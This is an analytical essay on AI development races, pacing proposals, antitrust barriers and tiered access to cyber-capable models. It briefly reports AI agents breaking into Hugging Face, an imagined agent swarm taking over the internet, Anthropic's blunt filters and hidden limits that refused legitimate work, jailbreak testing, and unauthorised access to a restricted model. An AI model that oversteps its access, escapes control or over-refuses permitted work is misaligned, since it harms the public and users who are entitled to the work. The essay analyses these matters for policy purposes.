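Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $10 billion, and each can release its new model early or test it for longer. If only one releases early, it takes the whole market. If both or neither do, they get $5 billion each. Each early release also imposes an expected accident cost, c, on each company, since an accident with one company's model can drive away the other's customers too. These figures are invented. The table lists the first company's result before the second's.

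| | Second company waits | Second company releases early |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 5, 5 | −c, 10 − c |
| First company releases early | 10 − c, −c | 5 − 2c, 5 − 2c |

Whatever its rival does, a company gains 5 and loses c by releasing early. If the rival waits, the company gets 10 − c by releasing early and 5 by waiting. If the rival releases early, the company gets 5 − 2c by also releasing early and −c by waiting. Both companies therefore release early when c is below 5.

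With c = 2, the two companies end up with 1 each, although they would have had 5 each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 6, both companies wait without needing an agreement or a law.

Companies race when the business each can take from its rival is worth more than the part of the accident cost it bears itself, so competition and danger are not enough to cause a race. The worst races happen just below this threshold. At c = 4.9, both companies lose 4.8, but either would lose slightly more if it waited while the other raced.

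The table doesn't include the public's losses. Even if each early release also did $100 billion of damage to the public, both companies would still rush at c = 2, unless courts or insurers made them pay for some of it, which would raise c.

The choice between releasing early and waiting depends as much on the size of the prize as on the danger. If many customers are slow to switch, a sole early releaser might get 7 and its rival 3. Being early then gains a company only 2, and both wait if c is above 2. Anthropic kept most of its customers in the third quarter of 2026 even though rivals had caught up, which suggests that a short lead wins much less than the whole market. The prize may be much larger if the lead helps a developer build the next model faster.

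### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

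A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care which team wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

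s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Teams are less careful when they have more rivals, when they dislike their rivals more, and when skill matters less compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

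| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous here when teams know everyone's skill. A leader can then be careful if its rival is weak, but it cuts safety to stay in front if its rival is close.

More teams also make the race more dangerous, except that they can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

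Frontier developers are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, since they can use public benchmarks to judge roughly how good their rivals' released models are. But the model behind the table has a single race with one winner, while real developers have overtaken one another several times and kept most of their customers.

Companies may race even when they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, much like the two companies at c = 4.9. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts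 resources from safety to speed, which raises the danger. Merging firms can therefore reduce the danger in some circumstances, as can limits on resources or a cautious public competitor.

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, which matches the two-company game. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

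That is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result about information, although it sounds like the opposite. Knowing that a rival is close behind makes companies less careful when they are racing, but once they have agreed to slow down, they need to know what their rivals are doing to trust the agreement.

### Three developers and a shared danger

Gan quantifies two forces in the two-company game, the business a developer wins by being early and the danger it creates for others but doesn't factor into its decisions. The scenario is the same one Gan used to study how developers should divide their compute. Development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

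In this model of competition, three developers each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses. Otherwise, each developer keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early helps a developer win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A developer that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together.

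Delay affects danger in two ways. Safety researchers have more time to learn, so developers reach each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. But developers also spend longer at each level, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. In the main scenario the first effect is larger, so delay makes everyone safer.

Suppose a month of delay by all three companies would raise the chance of survival by a twentieth, from 40% to 42%. A common rule that maximises their joint profits would require the delay. Receiving their money a month later would cost the companies 0.25% of its value, and one of them would still win the prize.

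A developer deciding alone would refuse. If it waits and its rivals don't, it gets only a third of the safety benefit, or about 1.7%. It loses 0.25% from the later payment and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. In general, a racing developer accepts a month of delay only if the same delay by everyone would improve the odds of survival by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly cost of waiting for money, κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = ½, this comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times the 0.25% that would satisfy a common rule.

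| Case | Compute for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

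If the common rule also came with a safety share of 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one developer alone cuts capability research to 0.06% of its compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. They slow down because they already have better odds of winning the prize and gain a little less from speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, just over a quarter of the reduction that rule would bring. The careful developer gives up most of its chance at the prize and would still be destroyed by a catastrophe at either rival.

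A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last either, since each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan also estimates how much of the danger comes from the prize. Removing the prize's link to speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. But if developers first count all the danger their own research adds, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33% while they are still competing for the prize, and removing the prize's link to speed then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates is easier to tempt with a prize. Averaging the two orders attributes about 65% of the gap to the prize.

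### How far to trust these numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are again the AI Futures Project's scenario figures, not measurements. Gan also assumed how hard developers race, setting the strength of the contest so that they would put half of their compute into capability research. The model therefore shows what a common rule might achieve if real developers are racing about this hard and the danger is about this great, but it isn't evidence of whether they are racing.

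If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. But the difference in risk between racing and following the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and on average less than half of the blame falls on the prize.

No strength of contest makes developers in the model settle on a 50% research share if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, or if full-speed development takes less than about 13 months. This isn't evidence that the race would stop. At low levels of danger, developers would put more than half of their compute into research even without a prize. If the contest keeps its original strength but full-speed development takes only nine or 12 months, they put 95% into research, the model's maximum.

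The first limit is awkward because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of the danger between 5% and 10%. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than these general estimates because the model assumes very fast development is already under way. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks the danger is 5% even with such fast development can't use the model's results.

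The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months throughout, which would multiply it almost 3,000-fold. By the end, 0.06% of the compute would be more than the developers owned in total at the start. It is hard to see who would pay for all those chips if models were barely improving. The model also leaves out developers' income from customers along the way and what the public loses by waiting for better medicines and cheaper services. A rule that allows a year's delay is easier to imagine, and in the model it still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

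### Open-weight substitutes

Restrictions also become less useful and more expensive when there is a good free alternative, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its safeguards.

The hypothetical safeguard described earlier costs a developer $125 million a year and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. Customers who leave over wrongful refusals account for $25 million of that cost. If an open-weight model appears that can do much of what the safeguard blocks, and half of the criminals switch to it, the safeguard prevents only $500 million of harm. If four times as many legitimate customers also leave, because they now have a cheap alternative, the lost profit rises to $100 million and the total cost to $200 million. The harm prevented per dollar of cost then falls from $8 to $2.50.

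The safeguard is still worth having in this example, and it is worth more if the open-weight model lags behind in the skills that make attacks dangerous. If a developer restricts a new skill for six months before open-weight models catch up, software companies have six months to repair the flaws that the skill would expose. But a developer earns most of a model's revenue while the model is new, so a restriction costs the developer most in the same months that it protects the public best.

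Openness could in theory slow a race down. In Gan's model, if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, no one could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Each developer's research would advance all of them equally, so each would also take into account all of the danger its research added. Real releases are much less open than this. Publishing a model's weights reveals much less than publishing the methods behind it, and developers usually withhold some findings or publish them late. Foreign rivals can also read whatever is published.

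### Do companies have to race?

*An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) questions the common belief that coordinating to not build more dangerous AI is extremely hard. Four of the people in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, has long argued that it isn't in a racer's interest to win a race towards something that will probably kill the winner too. Another essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also disputes the usual comparison of the race to that game.

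The two-company game partly supports them. If c is 6, rushing is a mistake whatever the rival does. Someone who sincerely believes their company's next model could end civilisation should set c far above 5.

Companies could still rush if each trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's. Suppose each expects to lose 1 from accidents if it releases early and 8 if its rival does. Each controls only its own release, so it compares a gain of 5 with a loss of 1 and rushes. If the true loss is 8 from each release, each company ends up at −11 (5 − 8 − 8). Developers founded by people who didn't trust anyone else to build AI safely may be especially prone to this.

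Fear that a rival will rush can also be enough to make a company rush. Suppose the first early release does 6 units of harm to both companies, but a second adds only 2 because most of the damage has already been done. If its rival waits, a company that rushes gains 5 and loses 6, so it does better to wait. If its rival rushes, a company that joins in gains 5 and loses only 2 more, so it does better to rush. Each company would therefore wait if it were sure the other would. This is a much easier problem than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither company is tempted to break a promise it believes the other will keep. If the heads of the leading developers mean what they say about the danger, they may be closer to this case than the usual talk of an arms race implies.

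A careful company might also make its rivals more careful instead of losing to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. Rivals can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When new employees joined because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Amodei writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

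This strategy probably works best for safety practices that are easy to see and don't slow a company down much. A rival might publish a risk report to please a few researchers it wants to hire, but it is unlikely to give up months of progress for them. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that such a company speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has made AI safer overall depends on whether its influence on rivals' safety practices outweighs the effect of speeding up the field. Amodei is confident that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but his confidence is not independent evidence.

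Competition also makes some products safer, because customers can leave a supplier whose model keeps making mistakes. In the two-company game, if a company that releases a faulty model early soon loses 3 of the 5 it gained, it rushes only when c is below 2. Competition has this effect only when the customers themselves suffer from the fault.

This benefit of competition also makes mergers less attractive as a way to slow a race. In Gan's model, a race between two developers is much safer than a race among three. But after a merger, a client unhappy with a faulty AI system would have one fewer developer to switch to, and prices would probably rise.

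### Attempts at a common rule

By the summer of 2026, people inside the leading companies were asking for limits on all AI developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Some OpenAI researchers went further and signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared the speed-up in AI development to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

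In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face suggested a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause possibly hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

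Pacing in this sense doesn't mean stopping all training. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and proposes three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check safety practices, training and incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
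- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes agreement difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

A developer can take the first step before its competitors do, because it would lose little of its lead. The second step follows from the race models, in which a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors and removes only part of the danger.

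According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also competes at the frontier, responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the danger worse but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning at the time. An equal slowdown would keep the developers in their current order, which suits the leader. That is a good reason to let someone else write the rule, but not to think the rule is unnecessary.

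On September 29, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Five of the companies develop AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and Nvidia makes chips. Gan describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's alignment and capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and on biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work.
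3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

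The accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before by speeding up. It can make the race less dangerous if the audits lead companies to do more safety work. If all three developers raised safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. Without that response, the chance would fall further. Making safety research more productive has a similar effect, and racing developers cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the gain by going faster.

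That is still a large reduction in danger for an agreement that doesn't limit speed. But the accord doesn't require a safety share of 25% or any other level, and the model can't predict how well the audits will work.

The accord gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic offered access to outside evaluators in mid-September, and two weeks later five other companies promised outside audits. The promises were easy to make together because they didn't require any company to slow down.

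In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. The last two would limit speed directly, which the accord does not. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that no one yet knows what pacing means in practice. Limiting research compute requires a definition of research, and a capability limit needs a test that developers can't game. If supporters don't work out the details in advance, Leicht expects policymakers to hastily adopt a flawed version.

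### Why companies can't simply agree

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because customers are usually worse off when companies stop competing. Two car makers that agreed to delay a better engine could keep selling the old one and save the cost of developing the new one.

A safety agreement between AI developers would look similar. In the two-company game with c = 2, an agreement to wait raises each company's profit from 1 to 5. A court would see rivals delaying a product and earning more. It would have to decide whether they had prevented accidents or had only reduced competition between themselves, though they might well have done both.

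Courts have given developers little guidance. Hovenkamp (2026) argues in *Restraints on Innovation* that restraints on innovation cause more harm than restraints on prices, yet relatively few antitrust decisions deal with them. US law treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which courts judge qualifying projects by a "rule of reason", weighing their effects instead of condemning them automatically. A shared method for testing models would be more likely to qualify than a shared limit on research. Gan also cites a law firm's note saying that even the regular meetings promised in the accord may raise antitrust concerns.

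An article in Lawfare argues that this legal uncertainty discourages developers from cooperating on safety, especially on a coordinated pause. One leading company has said it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but if the rivals discuss that offer in private, they may be discussing an illegal agreement.

Some critics think the companies exaggerate the difficulty. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption could protect agreements on prices or wages that have nothing to do with safety, but a narrower one could cover only safety standards and limits on research, and require a government official to attend the meetings.

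A limit set by law would avoid most of the problem, because developers would be obeying the government and wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals. The law would still need inspectors and penalties. With c = 2, a company that secretly rushes while its rival waits gets 8 instead of 5. A fine of just over 3 would deter it if inspectors were certain to catch it, but the fine would have to be more than 6 if they caught only half of the cheats.

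## Selling one model under different restrictions

A developer can sell the same model to different buyers under different limits without its rivals' consent. This practice, called tiered access, falls between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to no one.

### Why two versions can earn more than one

Tiered access pays when buyers differ both in how much they value a dangerous ability and in how likely they are to misuse it. The following illustration uses invented figures. A developer has two groups of customers:

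- Security firms, which it can vet, would bring in $100 million of profit a year with an unrestricted model. With a restricted model that refuses much of their work, they would bring in $20 million.
- Everyone else would bring in $500 million with the unrestricted model and $490 million with the restricted one, because few of them ever ask about attacks.

The unvetted customers would do $300 million of expected harm with the unrestricted model and $10 million with the restricted one. The security firms would do $5 million with the unrestricted model and none with the restricted one. Vetting costs $5 million.

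| What the developer sells | Profit before harm | Expected harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model to everyone | $600 million | $305 million | $295 million |
| Restricted model to everyone | $510 million | $10 million | $500 million |
| Unrestricted model to vetted firms only | $95 million | $5 million | $90 million |
| Unrestricted to vetted firms, restricted to the rest | $585 million | $15 million | $570 million |

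Selling two versions is best whether the developer pays for all the harm or only a little of it. A developer that could sell only one version would restrict it only if it expected to pay for more than about 31% of the harm, while one that could sell two would restrict the public version if it expected to pay for more than about 5%. Tiered access makes a restriction much cheaper for the developer because it exempts the customers who would lose most from the restriction.

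Companies also sell different versions of a product for reasons unrelated to safety. An airline may keep its cheap seats uncomfortable so that business travellers will pay for better ones. Anthropic doesn't appear to restrict its public model for this reason, since it now charges the same price per token for the vetted and public versions of its best model. It presumably gains from offering the vetted version because those customers can use the model for more of their work.

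### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

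Anthropic gave the model to a group of partners so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free credits and would then charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had better safeguards.

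By June 2, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later it released one new model in two versions. Anyone could buy Fable 5, while existing Glasswing users could move to Mythos 5, which lacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

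| Date in 2026 | Version | Who could use it | Price per million input and output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | $25 and $125, after free credits |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Any customer | $10 and $50 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, with some biologists to follow | $10 and $50 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Any customer | $8 and $40 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted users in security and life sciences | $8 and $40 |

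The price of the vetted version fell by 68% in seven months. Both versions were off the market for a time after the US government ordered a suspension in June.

In August, Anthropic began selling the results of Mythos 5's work to customers who couldn't use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product called Claude Security, in which the model scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert.

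Anthropic opened a more formal route to direct access on October 6. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels, all of which include Mythos:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised trial attacks and the tools for them. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each, and the target is two weeks.
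- Specialized Access covers trial attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic sets no target for these decisions.

Some uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model and then released it

Anthropic's explanation is that the model was dangerous and the safeguards then improved. If so, the public version should lack the dangerous skills, and it largely does. In tests reported by Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers kept it from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, although the tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outside testers separately spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a single method of getting around the safeguards on many kinds of request) and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made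 some progress towards one in a brief trial.

The timing is harder to reconcile with this explanation. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. On June 9, it called its safeguards robust enough. The June 2 statement most likely referred to safeguards that were both strong and precise, while Fable launched with strong but very imprecise ones. Anthropic probably settled for a cruder solution than it had hoped for.

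Limited computing capacity probably influenced how many people got the model and when, but not which requests Anthropic blocked. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that some sceptics suspected Anthropic simply lacked the chips to serve everyone. The company replied that its motive was purely safety. A shortage would lead to high prices and gradual access, and there were signs of both. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5, and Anthropic planned to remove Fable from subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. But a company that is only short of chips has no reason to give away credits or to check whether a buyer defends hospitals. A shortage also doesn't explain why Fable answers questions about tax but passes questions about malware to a weaker model.

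Publicity is another possible motive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from DeepLearning.AI, compares the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of disinformation. It concludes that Anthropic's caution may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt". The 10,000 flaws suggest that the danger was real and that publicity was not the whole explanation, though the count is Anthropic's and Lee mentions outside analysis that found the model less dangerous than advertised. The article also points out that a company has little to lose by waiting while its model is ahead of its competitors'. A company that delays a release out of sincere caution therefore gives up less, and the free advertising offsets some of what it does give up.

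Competition would lead a developer to release its model when rivals catch up, even if the safeguards are still rough. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* calls it the company's answer to Mythos. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares. Launching Fable with overly broad safeguards is consistent with a rushed launch, but competition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic was still vetting Mythos users in November.

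Danger therefore best explains what Anthropic restricts and for whom, while competition and chip supply better explain why the public release came in June with such blunt filters.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI had its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview appeared. By May it offered three levels of access for security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for working attack code for a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help instead. For a user approved under the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, the same model writes the code and tests it on a practice server, but won't attack a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialists who undergo stronger identity checks, will also attack a live system.

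OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and doesn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. As with Fable and Mythos, vetted customers mostly get fewer refusals rather than a more intelligent model. A version that refuses less costs the developer little to supply.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that selective access lets the companies earn money from their models' hacking skills while keeping those skills away from criminals. This fits the two-version illustration, in which the vetted firms bring in an extra $80 million before the cost of vetting.

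In biology, vetted customers can also get a different model. OpenAI offers approved organisations its main models for legitimate research and directs those that need more to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-sciences model, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that on May 29 OpenAI launched a programme that sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted outside developers who build tools against pandemics and biological attacks.

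Anthropic planned to remove the biology safeguards for selected researchers while keeping the cyber ones. A vaccine laboratory doesn't need help with hacking, so separate permissions can give it the biology help it needs without adding the risk of cyber misuse.

### Restrictions that protect the developer's business

A developer can also use restrictions to keep competitors from copying its model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may not have looked unusual on their own.

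Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* explains that leading developers have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-source rivals then imitate, and that they may never recover their costs if a free copy is good enough for most customers. Protection from copying therefore helps pay for the next model, much as a patent helps pay for the next drug. But patents are published and eventually expire, while a developer can keep its methods secret indefinitely.

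Anthropic's terms of service also forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Fable's safeguards against frontier model development, which Anthropic at first hid from users, helped enforce this rule. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected.

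Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic still lets itself use its best model for frontier research. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, gives the hypothetical example of Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build anything that competed with its own software. The article describes the division between Fable and Mythos as reasonable while security teams repair their systems.

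These critics have a strong case against the limit on building frontier models. A restriction is more likely to be about safety if it also binds the company that imposes it, or if trustworthy outsiders can get an exemption. Anthropic's cyber and biology limits meet the second condition. The limit on building frontier models meets neither. Anthropic does this work itself, and the verification programmes listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page cover only cybersecurity and life sciences, so even careful rivals are restricted. The case for limiting distillation is stronger, because copies without safeguards can be dangerous.

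Some restrictions serve both safety and commercial purposes. In June, Stratechery predicted that Anthropic would offer its models' abilities through products for particular kinds of work and restrict direct access in the name of safety, because a company that owns the product is harder to replace. Claude Security matched the first half of that prediction in August. It is safer than open access to Mythos, and it gives customers a reason to buy their security software from Anthropic. The second half looks weaker so far, because Anthropic has since widened direct access to Mythos.

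### Leaks

Tiered access fails if unvetted people can use the version reserved for vetted users. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, members of a group on the chat service Discord started using it without permission. They had guessed its web address from the way Anthropic names its models, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group reportedly used the model to build simple websites, but a criminal with the same access would have had more reason to keep it secret.

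Vetting can be useful even if it allows a few leaks. In the illustration, selling two versions is worth $70 million a year more than selling only the restricted one, and a leak that gave everyone the unrestricted model would add $290 million of harm. Selling both versions is therefore worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a leak is below about 24%. Most leaks would do less harm, because they reach fewer people and the developer can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers.

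The risk of a leak grows with the number of users. If each vetted organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one is 18% with 200 organisations and 86% with 2,000. Anthropic's three levels are a sensible response, since the largest group gets the least permissive access. The company also requires members to replace their access keys at least every seven days and limits the number of users at the two higher levels.

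### Outside researchers

Independent researchers who pose no threat can still lose access to the best models. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Fable's hidden limits on AI research "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the limits would also weaken the AI side of research into cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic can reply that the limits affected very little traffic, that users now see when one applies, and that independent security researchers can apply for Defense Access. AI researchers have no comparable programme, so this reply is weaker for them. It is also a poor answer for anyone who wanted to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in April, because the company chose who could test the model. Sceptics had to rely on its partners' results to judge whether the danger was real.

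### Large firms and allies

The first Glasswing partners were mostly very large organisations, and some, such as Amazon and Google, are also Anthropic's investors and suppliers. Anthropic did not publish the full list. Tech Brew cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos in April while CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, had no access. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security company with early access can find flaws that its competitors miss and sell better products, so the developer's choice of partners can decide which companies win in a market where it doesn't compete itself.

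There is a good argument for starting with large companies. A flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud endangers millions of people who have never dealt with Anthropic, and one repair protects them all. Volunteers maintain much of the other software that everyone relies on. To support its security, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and set aside $35 million in credits for similar work in August. But the argument for starting with large companies justifies a head start of a few months better than a permanent advantage. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In June, about 200 organisations had them.

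The October rules are much fairer than a private invitation list. Anyone can read the criteria, and a small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document its recent work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Smaller applicants are still at a disadvantage because they have fewer staff to gather evidence and meet the security requirements. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

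Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. For now, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. This makes the decision less dependent on a company with a commercial interest, but a power company in a country on bad terms with the United States may find it no easier to get access.

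## Governments as promoters, customers and gatekeepers

The US government, which now helps Anthropic decide who gets the least restricted access to Mythos, also buys AI for its own agencies and wants American companies to sell AI to the rest of the world. Most large governments play these three roles, and each role gives them a different reason to care about safety restrictions:

- A promoter wants economic growth, tax revenue and a lead over rival countries. It tends to oppose restrictions that slow its own companies down, though it likes those that stop foreign competitors from copying them.
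- A customer wants the most capable model it can buy, without conditions from the supplier.
- A gatekeeper decides which models companies may release and to whom. It answers to the public for harm, so it has a reason to count losses that developers ignore.

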